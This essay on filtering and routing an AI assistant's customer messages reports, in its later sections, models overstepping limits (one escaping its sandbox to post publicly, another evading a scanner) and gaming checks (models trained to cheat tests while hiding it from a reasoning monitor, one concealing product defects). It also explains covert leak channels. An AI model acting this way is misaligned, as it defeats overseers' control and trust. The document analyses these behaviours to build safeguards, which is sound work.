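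A badly written rule can block the action needed to satisfy it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, drafted a rule that blocked a retail agent's customer-lookup tools until the agent had identified the customer, which it needed those tools to do. The system found the same pattern in 4 of 53 draft rules for that policy. A message filter would have this fault if it blocked every message, including the one asking for the customer's email address, until the customer had confirmed that address.

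### Editing, and Ronacher's rewriter

Code can safely delete an exclamation mark, but replacing words is riskier. If a filter changes "credit reversal" to "refund" everywhere, it will also change the term in a reply to a customer who asked what "credit reversal" means on her bank statement, and the reply will no longer explain it.

Changing a message's tone affects too many words to handle in code, so it requires a rewriter, which is a second model call that rewords the message before delivery. Ronacher tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from Google. It added delay, though he doesn't say how much, and made the text worse. He blames this partly on the model's wording and partly on how little context it had about the task. Giving it more of the main agent's context made it expensive and didn't fully solve the problem. The rewriter also sometimes revealed information he wanted to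 leave out, such as the steps that led to the result.

The refund message could go wrong in the same ways. A rewriter given only "It should reach your card by 10 March" and an instruction to sound warm might write "Your money will be with you on 10 March!", which turns an estimate into a promise. Giving it the order record would help prevent this, but the record also contains the note about the fraud review, which the rewriter might then mention. The filter therefore has to check the rewritten text.

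Two-pass generation also sends one call's text to another, and in Fan's tests it recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy that two models had lost when they had to answer in a required format. The results are compatible because the second call in two-pass generation only has to copy a finished answer into fields. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) points out that the reasoning in such a pipeline is identical to the free-text version, so only the extraction of the answer can differ.

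The right wording for a rewrite can depend on facts outside the message, such as whether the customer has already complained twice. Ronacher's rewriter was also a separate, quick model, while Fan's models reformatted their own answers. Ronacher's trial is a good reason to distrust a quick rewriter that sees only part of the task, but it doesn't show how well the main model would revise its own message.

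### Rejecting a message with a reason

A rejection gives the rewording to the model that wrote the message, which already has the conversation and the order record in its prompt. Suppose it submits this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "text": "Good news! Your £38 refund passed our fraud review and we approved it on 3 March. It should reach your card by 10 March."
  }
}
```

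The filter finds two faults and returns both as the result of the call:

```json
{
  "status": "rejected",
  "delivered": false,
  "faults": [
    {"rule": "internal checks", "fix": "Leave out the fraud review. Keep the amount and dates."},
    {"rule": "punctuation", "fix": "Remove the exclamation mark."}
  ],
  "attempts_left": 2
}
```

The model calls the tool again with "We approved your refund of £38 on 3 March. It should reach your card by 10 March." The filter passes this version. The retry takes one more model call.

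Some evidence suggests that telling the model why its message was rejected helps. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a phone app, describes retry prompts that stated the fault, for example that a word had seven letters when the app had asked for five. The developers saw much better compliance than when they repeated the original prompt, though they give no figures. The model often repeated a rejected word unless the prompt ruled it out. In a small test by Handschuh and colleagues, a model asked to repair a draft succeeded at the first request in 5 of 10 cases, and in all 10 once the error message named the fix. *Environment Steering* (2026) also tells the model which records to use for its new arguments, so a model that has exposed the wrong patient's details can answer from the right patient's record.

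An early version of this loop appeared in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty et al., 2023) let programmers attach rules to a call. If the output broke a rule, DSPy retried the call with the failed output and an error message. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, retries raised the share of quiz questions in valid JSON from 37.6% to 98.8%, and the share that met all the requirements for a valid question from 30.5% to 70.5%.

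More recent models also usually produce valid output when they can retry. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON with strict limits on length and wording, and allowed up to three retries with the validation error attached. The models produced valid output on 75.7% of first attempts. After retries, only 25 of 2,896 outputs were still invalid, and seven of the nine models had none.

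Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 failures. Each time, it had wrapped its JSON in code block marks, which the validator couldn't read, and had made one field too long. The error mentioned only the unreadable JSON. In 23 of the cases, Haiku used two attempts on the wrapper and had only one left when it received the length error. GPT-4o-mini accounted for the other failure, which broke the one rule the prompt hadn't stated.

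Verma therefore recommends looking inside the wrapper and reporting what else is wrong, but didn't test whether this helps. The study also didn't include retries without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of another try.

Retries also helped in a very different task. In *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), models with little reasoning produced valid set-ups for an optimisation program in 24 of 45 runs at first and 44 of 45 after retries. But a retry can't supply an ability that the model lacks. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model got one retry, with the reason for the rejection, whenever the software rejected its code patch, and that none of these retries produced an accepted patch. All of these checks concern structure, so the results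 are little evidence of whether a model can correct a message that a judge has called cold.

The assistant may also tell the customer why something was rejected. In one *NOMOS* case, a booking call failed on a formatting error and the agent retried without telling the customer. The policy check blocked the second attempt because the customer's confirmation had covered only the first. The agent then told the customer that an "automated policy gate" had blocked the booking, and passed the case to a person. That disclosure was fairly harmless, but the shop wouldn't want its assistant to write "I'm not allowed to mention the fraud review," so messages about rejections need the same checks as any others.

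### Fixing the form and leaving the fault

A model can also use its retries on the wrong problem. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model diagnosed its mistake and tried again, with a limit of five trials. It wrote the diagnosis freely in one version, while in the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types and write a correction rule.

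Accuracy was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with constrained ones. The first constrained diagnosis was a formatting error in 96 of 100 cases, and in 58 cases the model repeated the same formatting error in every trial. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing", in which the model keeps adjusting the form of its answer without fixing the mistake in its reasoning.

Fan summarises the finding as models putting format compliance before reasoning, but the experiment can't support a claim that broad. It used one small model and 100 questions, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). Zhou also chose the questions according to how the free version had done on them. Zhou attributes the gap to strict formatting overloading the model, but *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that this is a hypothesis and that the experiment didn't measure it.

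Many of the answers may really have failed because of their format. The test accepted only exact matches, so it rejected "Three" where the expected answer was "three centuries". On that question, the constrained version found the fix, while the free version repeated "Three". Zhou considers strict matching the main reason formatting diagnoses were so common.

Zhou's study constrained a model's diagnosis of its own errors and didn't test message filters, but the feedback was similar to that from a filter that returns only "rejected". It indicated that the model's answer was incorrect but not why, and the model's diagnosis was a guess that the format was wrong. With so little feedback, a shop's AI assistant might remove an exclamation mark and leave in a condescending sentence. Zhou suggests temporarily lifting the constraints if a correction keeps failing. Handschuh and colleagues use a simpler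 safeguard, ending the loop when the same error message comes back twice in a row.

### When retries run out

Singhvi and colleagues let programmers choose what happens if the output still breaks a rule after the last retry. The program stops if the rule is an `Assert`, or logs a warning and continues if it is a `Suggest`. The shop needs both, since it can deliver a message with a fourth sentence but not one containing another customer's address. Stopping silently would leave the customer without a reply, so the filter sends a notice that staff wrote in advance, such as "We need a little longer to look into this. A colleague will email you today."

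According to Joshi's catalogue, a refused reply should never appear as the answer. Joshi's own harness failed 14 of the 30 checklist items, including the one on refusals and content filters. Joshi also warns that retry limits can multiply. If the filter allows two resubmissions and the harness restarts a failed turn up to twice, a single reply could take nine attempts, so the harness needs one limit for the whole episode.

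A person who reviews a held message needs to see the conversation, the rule the message broke and any comment from the judge. In Handschuh and colleagues' design for such hand-overs, the model's assessment is attached to the case as a note and does not determine the outcome. Approval should cover only the exact text that the person read. Otherwise the model could reword the message afterwards and send something nobody has approved. Holding a message also delays it, so if the refund customer writes at midnight, she may not get a two-sentence reply until morning.

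### Obeying the rule and missing its purpose

A fixed rule describes words, while the operator usually cares about their effect on the reader. The shop might find messages like these in its log:

| What the shop wants | Fixed rule | A message that passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | No more than three sentences | One sentence of 90 words |
| No flattery | Never write "Great question" | "You clearly keep very careful records." |
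| No condescension | Never write "As I already said" | "The date is the number after the word 'by'." |

If the error message names only a word, the model can clear the error by replacing that word, without intending to evade the rule.

When Singhvi and colleagues had a language model write tweets, retries raised the share without hashtags from 19.8% to 67.6%, but the share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and the overall quality score stayed at about 30%. The researchers suspect that fixing one fault sometimes brought back another. The result was more extreme in a version without retries, in which software had selected example tweets for the prompt. None of the tweets it produced had hashtags, but only 2.0% were engaging.

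Some rules can't be turned into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes converting an agent's written instructions into enforceable code. The conversion left out a rule against unverified claims of completion, because applying it requires understanding whether the agent has claimed success. In the shop, a classifier could handle that step by recognising "I've contacted the courier" as a claim, and code could then check the log for a call to the courier.

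Checking for personal data also requires both fixed rules and a model, because a card number has a recognisable pattern but a name often doesn't. In a hackathon project's test on 300 synthetic documents, fixed rules found 38.7% of the personal details and an 8-billion-parameter model found 57.7%. Handschuh and colleagues report these figures but didn't rerun the test.

To check tone, an operator can ask a judge model whether a customer would find the message condescending. This catches more than a list of phrases would, but the model will also make mistakes, so the operator needs to compare its judgments with people's ratings before relying on it.

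### Suppressing phrases while the model writes

Software can enforce a list of banned phrases while the model is still generating the text. The crudest way is to forbid certain tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Forbidding "cat" also rules out every other word that starts with that token.

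Their own method, the Antislop sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers the probability of that token and draws again:

*p*(new) = *p*(old) × 10^(−10*s*)

The strength *s* runs from 0 to 1. At *s* = 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth of its former value. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. In the paper's example, the word's probability drops from 99% to 0.99%, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.05%, so the sampler still picks "tapestry". With a setting like this, the shop could discourage "credit reversal" and still explain the term to a customer who asks.

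The researchers tested lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering the quality of the writing, as scored by another model. Token bans lowered the score at 8,000 patterns to 28 out of 100, from about 68 for the unmodified model. The sampler can also match whole constructions, and it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" in a separate test.

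This backtracking slowed text generation by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, and a shop's list would be far shorter. They also trained Gemma to avoid the phrases, which removes the delay. The trained versions used 83% to 92% fewer of the phrases, with little change in writing quality.

Suppression avoids the extra model call that a rejection requires, but it works only if the operator has access to the model's token probabilities. Like any list of banned words, it can also miss variants. Earlier translation research cited by Paech and colleagues found that models can get around a ban with a small spelling change or a related word. Suppression is more complicated for an assistant with a message tool, because a ban on "fraud" should apply to the `text` argument but not to the private text, where the word is useful.

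### How many good messages a filter stops

Most messages are harmless, so a filter with a low error rate can still stop more good messages than bad ones. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 messages, 2% are bad. A filter that catches 90% of the bad ones (its recall) and wrongly stops 3% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate) would stop 180 bad messages and 294 good ones.

| | Stopped | Delivered | Total |
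|---|---|---|---|
| Bad messages | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good messages | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All messages | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Only 38% of the stopped messages are bad. If *b* is the share of bad messages, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of stopped messages that are bad = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the model improves and only 0.5% of its messages are bad, the share of flagged messages that are bad falls to 13%, although the filter is no worse. In the original example, cutting false alarms from 3% to 0.5% raises that share to 79%.

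The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged message. If the shop holds all 474 flagged messages and a person spends two minutes on each, the review takes almost 16 hours. If the filter rejects them instead, the model makes 474 more calls, and the 294 good messages arrive late and perhaps slightly worse.

Rejecting a bad message gives the model another chance to get one past the filter each time it resubmits. In a pessimistic case, each new version is as bad as the last and the filter misses 10% of them independently. With two resubmissions, the chance that one version gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so the shop would deliver 54 bad messages instead of 20. The number would be lower if the model corrected most of its faults, but a filter can still give less protection inside a retry loop than its recall on single messages suggests.

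Combining checks catches more bad cases but also stops more good ones. In another hackathon project that Handschuh and colleagues describe, an agent had to decide which synthetic invoices to pay. Of 300 that it should have refused, the model alone let through 178 and code checks alone let through 89. When either the model or the code checks could block a payment, the agent paid none of the 300, but it held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In a blind run before the developers had added some of the checks, the combination let through 29 of 600.

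### The delay before the customer sees anything

Chat products often stream direct replies, so the customer starts reading while the model is still writing. A filter that checks whole messages has to wait until the model finishes. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 40-token refund message takes less than a second to write, so the customer would hardly notice the delay. A 500-token explanation takes ten seconds, and the judge and any retries add to that.

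The harness could show the text before the check finishes and withdraw it if the check fails. Under Joshi's rule for abandoned replies, the harness must either withdraw the partial text everywhere it appeared or keep it and mark it as partial. In both cases the customer has already read "fraud review", and an email can't be withdrawn.

Published timings for loops like this are scarce, and they come from heavier tasks than customer messages. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), one model wrote deliberately flawed solutions, another judged them, and rejected drafts went back for another attempt. The slowest 5% of cases took more than five minutes, and the 5% with the highest token use took more than 63,000 tokens. A version with a small local classifier as the judge used no API tokens for judging, and its token use varied much less. Such a classifier would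 suit the shop's live chat if it is accurate enough. The slower judge would be acceptable for an email that the customer may open an hour later.

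## What a single outlet offers oversight, and its gaps

Suppose the refund customer complains that the assistant promised her the money by 5 March. If every message goes through `send_message`, the shop can search its log for calls about order 4417 and read what she received. The harness can also require approval for a call, enforce limits or refuse delivery. The shop keeps this control only while the assistant has no other way to reach people, but many assistants have several other ways.

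### What the shop gains

When an assistant replies directly, an auditor has to work out which of the model's texts the interface displayed. If it replies only through a message tool, each message can have one log entry containing the text the model submitted, the filter's result, the text after any edits and the chat service's response. The shop can then look beyond a single complaint, for instance by finding every message sent in March that gave a refund date and comparing those dates with the order records.

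The system can also hold the same call until a person approves it. The shop might let the assistant offer up to £25 of goodwill credit without approval and hold any message that offers more. But the assistant could then offer £20 in each of five messages, a total of £100 that nobody approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this weakness in agents that work for hours or days, whose actions can each look acceptable but together produce a result the user would have refused.

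OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions where its model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the missed actions to be of low severity but published no counts. The shop's equivalent would be a running total of the credit offered to each customer.

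Limits on recipients and frequency are simpler. If the harness takes the address from the order record and the tool has no address field, the model can't email the wrong customer through that tool. A counter can stop an agent stuck in a loop from sending 40 updates about a late parcel. But operators need to check whether a limit applies to incoming or outgoing messages. OpenClaw's group allowlists control who can trigger the agent, while a separate setting, `sendPolicy`, can block outgoing messages.

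Silence by default also makes some mistakes harmless. If the model comments on a room event without calling the tool, OpenClaw keeps the remark private and leaves it out of the chat history, so later prompts don't present it as something the room heard.

A note written outside the message tool, such as "Fraud review over, refund live", stays off the customer's screen unless the model copies it into a message. Tool-only delivery withholds the note whatever its wording, whereas a filter has to recognise a sensitive sentence before blocking it.

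### The reference monitor test

Computer security has an old test for claims of this kind. In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's recommendations for stopping a malicious user with a legitimate account. The central idea was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do.

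The checking mechanism must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the system suspends the check for some programs, then under Anderson's rule those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the last two requirements themselves.

Anderson applied the test to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran without this restriction. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Several attempts to break into it had succeeded.

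For the shop, the assistant is the program, the customer's chat is what it uses, and the filter on `send_message` is the check. The test is stricter than the shop needs for ordinary mistakes, since a filter that checks 95% of messages will still catch most tactless ones. It is appropriate when the shop wants to guarantee that something can't happen, or when customers may try to manipulate the assistant.

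### Messages that never reach the filter

OpenClaw's `message_tool` mode does not meet the "always invoked" requirement in ordinary use. The table lists exceptions documented on OpenClaw's *Groups* and *Configuration* pages.

| What appears in the chat | Where it comes from | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The response to a command | OpenClaw's own software | For typed commands in groups, the sender must be authorised |
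| A reply in a thread that a plugin has taken over | The plugin | The operator's choice of plugins |
| A notice that a long task has finished | OpenClaw's own software | Not described |
| Output that the harness classes as host-owned, such as a file from the model provider's own features | The harness | `sendPolicy` can block it |
| The model's closing text, when settings make the message tool unavailable | The model | A diagnostic command warns the operator |

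Most of these pose little risk to tone or confidentiality, because ordinary software writes command responses and completion notices. Plugins need more attention, and under Anderson's rule the shop would have to examine each one that can post to customers as carefully as it examines the filter.

The last exception matters most because it publishes the model's own words. If someone at the shop disabled the message tool by mistake, the customer would receive closing text that the model had treated as private. That fallback is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a shop whose assistant handles fraud notes would do better to stop delivery and alert staff.

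A check at the point where the harness passes text to the chat service would cover more output than a check on the message tool. `sendPolicy` already applies to host-owned output in this way.

### Other ways out

An agent with other tools can reach people without posting a chat message. It can run a program that sends an email, submit a contact form in a browser, or save a file to a folder that others can open. None of these actions calls `send_message`, so that tool's filter and log would not cover them.

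Anderson's panel similarly thought the Air Force could secure a query system on existing machines if trustworthy people had built it and users could only submit queries. It did not think the same was possible for machines on which users could write and run their own programs. An assistant with only `lookup_order` and `send_message` resembles the query system. If the shop adds a tool for running code, it must also control what that code can access.

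OpenClaw gives an example configuration for an owner who trusts private chats more than groups. The agent keeps all its tools in private chats. In groups, it works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, with tools for messaging but none for running code or handling files. Sandboxes can fail, however. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a long-running internal model had bypassed its sandbox restrictions and posted results to a public GitHub repository, although its instructions allowed it to post only to Slack.

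### Tampering and verification

The filter's settings need the same protection as its code. OpenClaw applies changes to its message settings as soon as someone saves the file, so an agent with permission to write to that file could switch its own delivery from `message_tool` to `automatic`. The shop should therefore keep the filter, its settings and the log where the agent can't change them.

Rules about people can also be open to tampering. OpenClaw lets operators give extra tools to particular senders, identified by display name or account ID. It recommends account IDs because people can change their display names. If a rule gave extra tools to anyone called "Priya", another member of the group could get them by changing his display name to "Priya".

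A judge model takes the message, and perhaps the customer's earlier words, as part of its prompt, so instructions hidden in that text could influence its verdict. Fixed rules, such as code that counts sentences, don't have this weakness.

The two kinds of check differ even more in size. A programmer can read the few lines that take the address from the order record and test every path through them. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of parameters, so the shop has to judge it by samples of its output. Anderson was sceptical of relying on teams hired to break into a system, because a team that finds no flaw hasn't shown that there are none.

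Testing can give the shop a rough upper limit on how often the judge misses a message. Suppose testers write 300 messages that mention the fraud review in different ways, and the judge catches all of them. If *p* is the judge's true miss rate, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The shop can be fairly confident that the judge misses no more than one such message in a hundred, but only if real messages resemble the test messages. The limit doesn't cover wordings the testers didn't think of.

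The shop can verify that `send_message` delivers only to the customer on the order, but it can only estimate how often a message will reveal the fraud review.

### What an approved message can still reveal

A filter that checks every message still has to let most of them through, and those messages can carry information that the filter doesn't recognise. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to anyone else, including the program's owner.

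In one of Lampson's examples, the program's owner has to receive a bill for the work, so the program could encode some of the customer's data in the amounts. Restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data: storage that someone else reads later, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. The message tool is a legitimate channel. If a filter would accept *N* versions of a message, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ *N* bits. With 16 acceptable versions of the refund message, that is 4 bits, so 50 such messages could carry 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text, even if every message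 were accurate and polite.

This kind of leak needs a recipient who knows the code, so it is a remote risk for a shop assistant answering ordinary customers. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of language models hiding information in apparently harmless text.

A more likely leak involves no code. Suppose customers ask whether a fraud check delayed their refund, and the assistant answers "No" when there was no check and "I can't discuss internal checks" when there was one. Both answers would pass a filter that looks for disclosures, but a customer can infer from the second that there was a check. Delays can also leak information. If the shop holds messages overnight only when an order has a fraud note, customers may learn that a wait means there is a note.

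Lampson's remedy, called masking, is to let the person who runs the program decide everything it puts into these channels. The shop could give the same answer to everyone who asks about internal checks. It could go further and make the assistant choose from eight prewritten messages, with the harness filling in dates and amounts from the order record. The choice of message would then carry at most 3 bits, but the shop would lose most of the flexibility it wanted from a language model. To hide differences in timing, the shop would have to delay ordinary replies to match the slow ones. Lampson recognised that such measures could take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the size of a leak as a less demanding alternative.

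It is often easier to withhold the secret from the assistant. In Lampson's account, a cautious customer gives the program only the data it needs. The refund answer needs an amount and two dates, so `lookup_order` could omit the fraud note. The assistant then couldn't reveal the note in any wording, although the shop might need a different tool for staff who investigate fraud.

The restrictions also have to cover any helpers. Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. Similarly, when OpenClaw's rules limit the tools available for a sender's request, any helper agents created for that request have the same limits.

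An audit is less useful against leaks than against wrong answers. Lampson points out that a wrong result leaves the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. The shop's log would clearly show a false refund date, but an auditor could read a message that revealed the fraud review and see nothing wrong.

### Private text as evidence

Delivered messages show what the assistant told people but not why. Private text can sometimes show the reason. In the earlier example of a returned item, if the model calculated £14 in its notes but told the customer £32, a monitor comparing the two would find the mistake.

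It can also expose deliberate evasion. In another incident described by OpenAI, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model found a way around the scanner and openly described what it was doing in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, so a monitor could have detected the evasion just by reading the text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may reveal its intentions. Some tasks are so hard that the model can't complete them without writing down intermediate steps. On easier tasks, models may write out their reasoning out of habit. That habit is less dependable because a model could stop writing out its reasoning and still do the task. The note about the fraud review comes from an easier task, since the model could have sent the refund message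 without writing it.

Private text is probably weaker evidence than a reasoning model's chain of thought. Developers usually reward reasoning models for the final result without scoring the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training has discouraged in the answer. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with older models that think aloud because they are prompted to, and whose written reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output. Private text is also ordinary output, so it is reasonable to expect the same pressure there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring for safety, but models may find private text easier to disguise.

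Even the chain of thought is an incomplete guide to how a model reached its answer. Anwar and colleagues tested whether adding a stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. They found a stretch with a clear effect of that size in only 42% of gpt-oss-120b's chains on graduate-level science questions, and in 15% of the smaller gpt-oss-20b's chains on ethical judgments. Some of the other chains may have had smaller effects, but a reader can't assume that a plausible explanation played a large part in the answer.

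In a separate test, two monitor models read part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and predicted whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was between 61% and 68% on three sets of requests, compared with 50% for guessing.

A note that admits to a false promise is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of such an admission is poor evidence that the message is honest. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that when a model doesn't need to think aloud, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

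### Training on the filter's verdicts

A shop with thousands of logged verdicts might want to use them to train its assistant. Training changes the model and so affects every later conversation, whereas a rejection affects only the conversation in which it occurs.

Suppose the model notes privately, "Tell her the date is guaranteed so she stops asking," and sends the guarantee. A judge that reads both texts rejects the message, and the shop trains the model to avoid rejections. The model could improve its score either by no longer making false guarantees or by making the same guarantee without the revealing note. If the judge relied on the note, it would treat both the same.

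Baker and colleagues (2025) studied training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning. As Anwar and colleagues summarise it, such training can teach the model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to see in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues produced a severe case themselves by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs that passed visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then used hidden tests to distinguish programs that worked from those that passed only the visible tests, and counted the latter as cheating.

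They deliberately selected a version of the model that cheated often and concealed it. They then tried to repair it with further training that used no verdicts from the monitor. This training rewarded reasoning from which the model's answer was easier to predict:

reward = [log *P*(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average *P*(answer | each sampled reasoning))] ÷ length of answer

The average covers several chains of reasoning that the model wrote for the same problem. Suppose there are four, and the answer has an 80% probability after its own reasoning but almost none after the other three. The average is about 20%, and the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4 before dividing by length. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The full method also limits how far the model can change its answer after a given chain of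 reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

| Version of the model | Cheating programs | Working programs | Cheats that the monitor flagged | Other programs that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

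Before the repair, the monitor flagged programs that weren't cheating about twice as often as those that were. The 1.4% figure comes from one selected version, so it shows how bad the problem can become but not its usual severity. The repair helped considerably, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

Hiding the private text from the judge removes the direct pressure to disguise it, but some indirect pressure may remain. Korbak and colleagues explain that the same parameters help produce both the reasoning and the output, so training the output to look good could also change the reasoning. Hadida and colleagues (2026), cited by Anwar and colleagues, found that supervising only the output can lead a model to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If the shop penalised every message containing "fraud", the model might also stop using the word in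 its private notes, where an auditor would want to see it.

Training a model on documents that describe a monitor can also affect its reasoning. In a customer-support experiment that Anwar and colleagues reproduced, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found it planning to conceal defects. None of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning, and the researchers didn't reward or penalise the model's reasoning. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 56% of the time, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the full repair method, the model denied defects 25% of the time, and the monitor caught 93% of those denials. The model had been trained to deceive, so these rates don't predict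 how an ordinary customer-support assistant would behave.

Private text can also end up in training by accident, particularly if a log stores it beside the message. OpenAI found that graders, the models that score outputs during training, had scored chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Accidental scoring therefore doesn't always ruin private text as evidence, but the risk is easy to avoid.

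A developer that trains the model on a judge's verdicts should show the judge only the message and apply the training updates only to the words in the `text` argument. It should also have people audit a sample of conversations, and it should keep their findings out of training so that it has a measure the model hasn't been trained to satisfy. These precautions reduce the direct training pressure on private text but can't rule out indirect effects.

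### What users can check

Hiding the working text spares customers much clutter, but it also hides information they could use to check an answer. A customer who expected £32 for her returned item and reads only "We'll refund £14" can't tell whether the assistant applied the discount rule correctly. If the assistant writes "I've contacted the courier," she can't see whether it did.

A detail view solves this for some users. OpenClaw's `/verbose` command shows summaries of tool calls and progress, which are hidden by default. OpenAI gave users of its long-running model better ways to inspect a session, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. This suits a programmer whose files the agent is editing, but a full view would show the refund customer the fraud note. In a group chat, the setting applies to the shared session, so everyone could see details meant for one person.

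Making private text visible could also make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues consider whether developers should show users the chain of thought so that users can report problems. They make no recommendation, because complaints and legal worries might push developers to train the reasoning to look safe. The shop would be similarly tempted if customers complained about blunt private notes.

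Logs avoid that problem, but the customer depends on the shop to disclose what they contain, for example in a dispute about whether the assistant contacted the courier. The shop could offer customers a copy of their messages and the relevant actions, with times and outcomes but without internal notes. That would settle the question about the courier without revealing the fraud review.

In most replies, the shop can include the evidence in the message: "You paid £104. The items you're keeping cost £90 without the discount, which only applies to orders over £100, so we'll refund £14." The customer can check this against her receipt, and a link to the order page would let her confirm the refund's status without relying on what the assistant says.

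## Checking ordinary replies instead of using a message tool

The shop can keep the fraud review out of its messages without `send_message`. When the model answers the refund customer in ordinary text, the harness receives that text before she does and can check it with the same rules and judge. A message tool also lets the model choose when to write and to whom, so whether to require one depends on how much the shop needs those abilities.

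### Filtering a direct reply

Suppose the model ends its turn with "Good news! Your £38 refund passed our fraud review and should reach your card by 10 March." The response contains no tool call, so the harness would normally end the loop and show the text. A filtering harness checks the text first. If it finds the mention of the fraud review, it adds a message to the conversation: "The customer has not seen your last reply. Write it again without mentioning internal checks." It then calls the model again and checks the new version. This takes one extra model call, the same as rejecting a tool call.

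With a message tool, the model receives the rejection in the tool's result. A direct reply has no tool result, so the harness has to add a message and choose that message's role. The gpt-oss format ranks developer messages above user messages, so a correction that the model must follow is better sent as a developer message.

Leaving the rejected draft in the history is safer than replacing it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards the model's saved reasoning when an application edits earlier parts of a conversation, which can lower the quality of later answers. Adding the correction at the end avoids such an edit. The correction has to make clear that the customer never saw the draft, or the model may refer to it.

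The filter also has to cover any progress notes the product shows. Otherwise a note such as "Fraud review over, checking the refund now" could reach the customer before the filter checks the final text.

Direct replies can also go missing, because a reasoning model may use up its token allowance before it writes any visible text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first to prevent this. The API marks such a response `incomplete` and gives the reason, so the harness can detect the failure and try again. A reply stranded outside the message tool, by contrast, can look like a turn that finished properly.

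### What needs a tool

The harness can check the content of an ordinary reply as long as it can hold the text before delivery, but the text has no address field for choosing a recipient. To tell the warehouse about a lost parcel, the model needs a tool that accepts a recipient, or the harness has to extract one from the text. The Claude Code team tried something similar with its formatted questions and found the format unreliable.

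Timing is a less clear-cut case. Without a message tool, a model can still write several progress notes in one turn, and a customer with the chat open will see them. But if she left an hour ago, the harness can't easily determine which notes should trigger a notification on her phone, whereas a tool call makes that choice explicit.

If a background agent sends only one report, at the end of its work, to someone whose address the harness already has, the harness can email the agent's closing text without an email tool. That would prevent stranded replies. It might also help with tone, which Ronacher found easier to steer in the main loop's text than in his email tool. He doesn't explain why his team chose a tool instead. An agent that has to send an email halfway through its work would still need an email tool.

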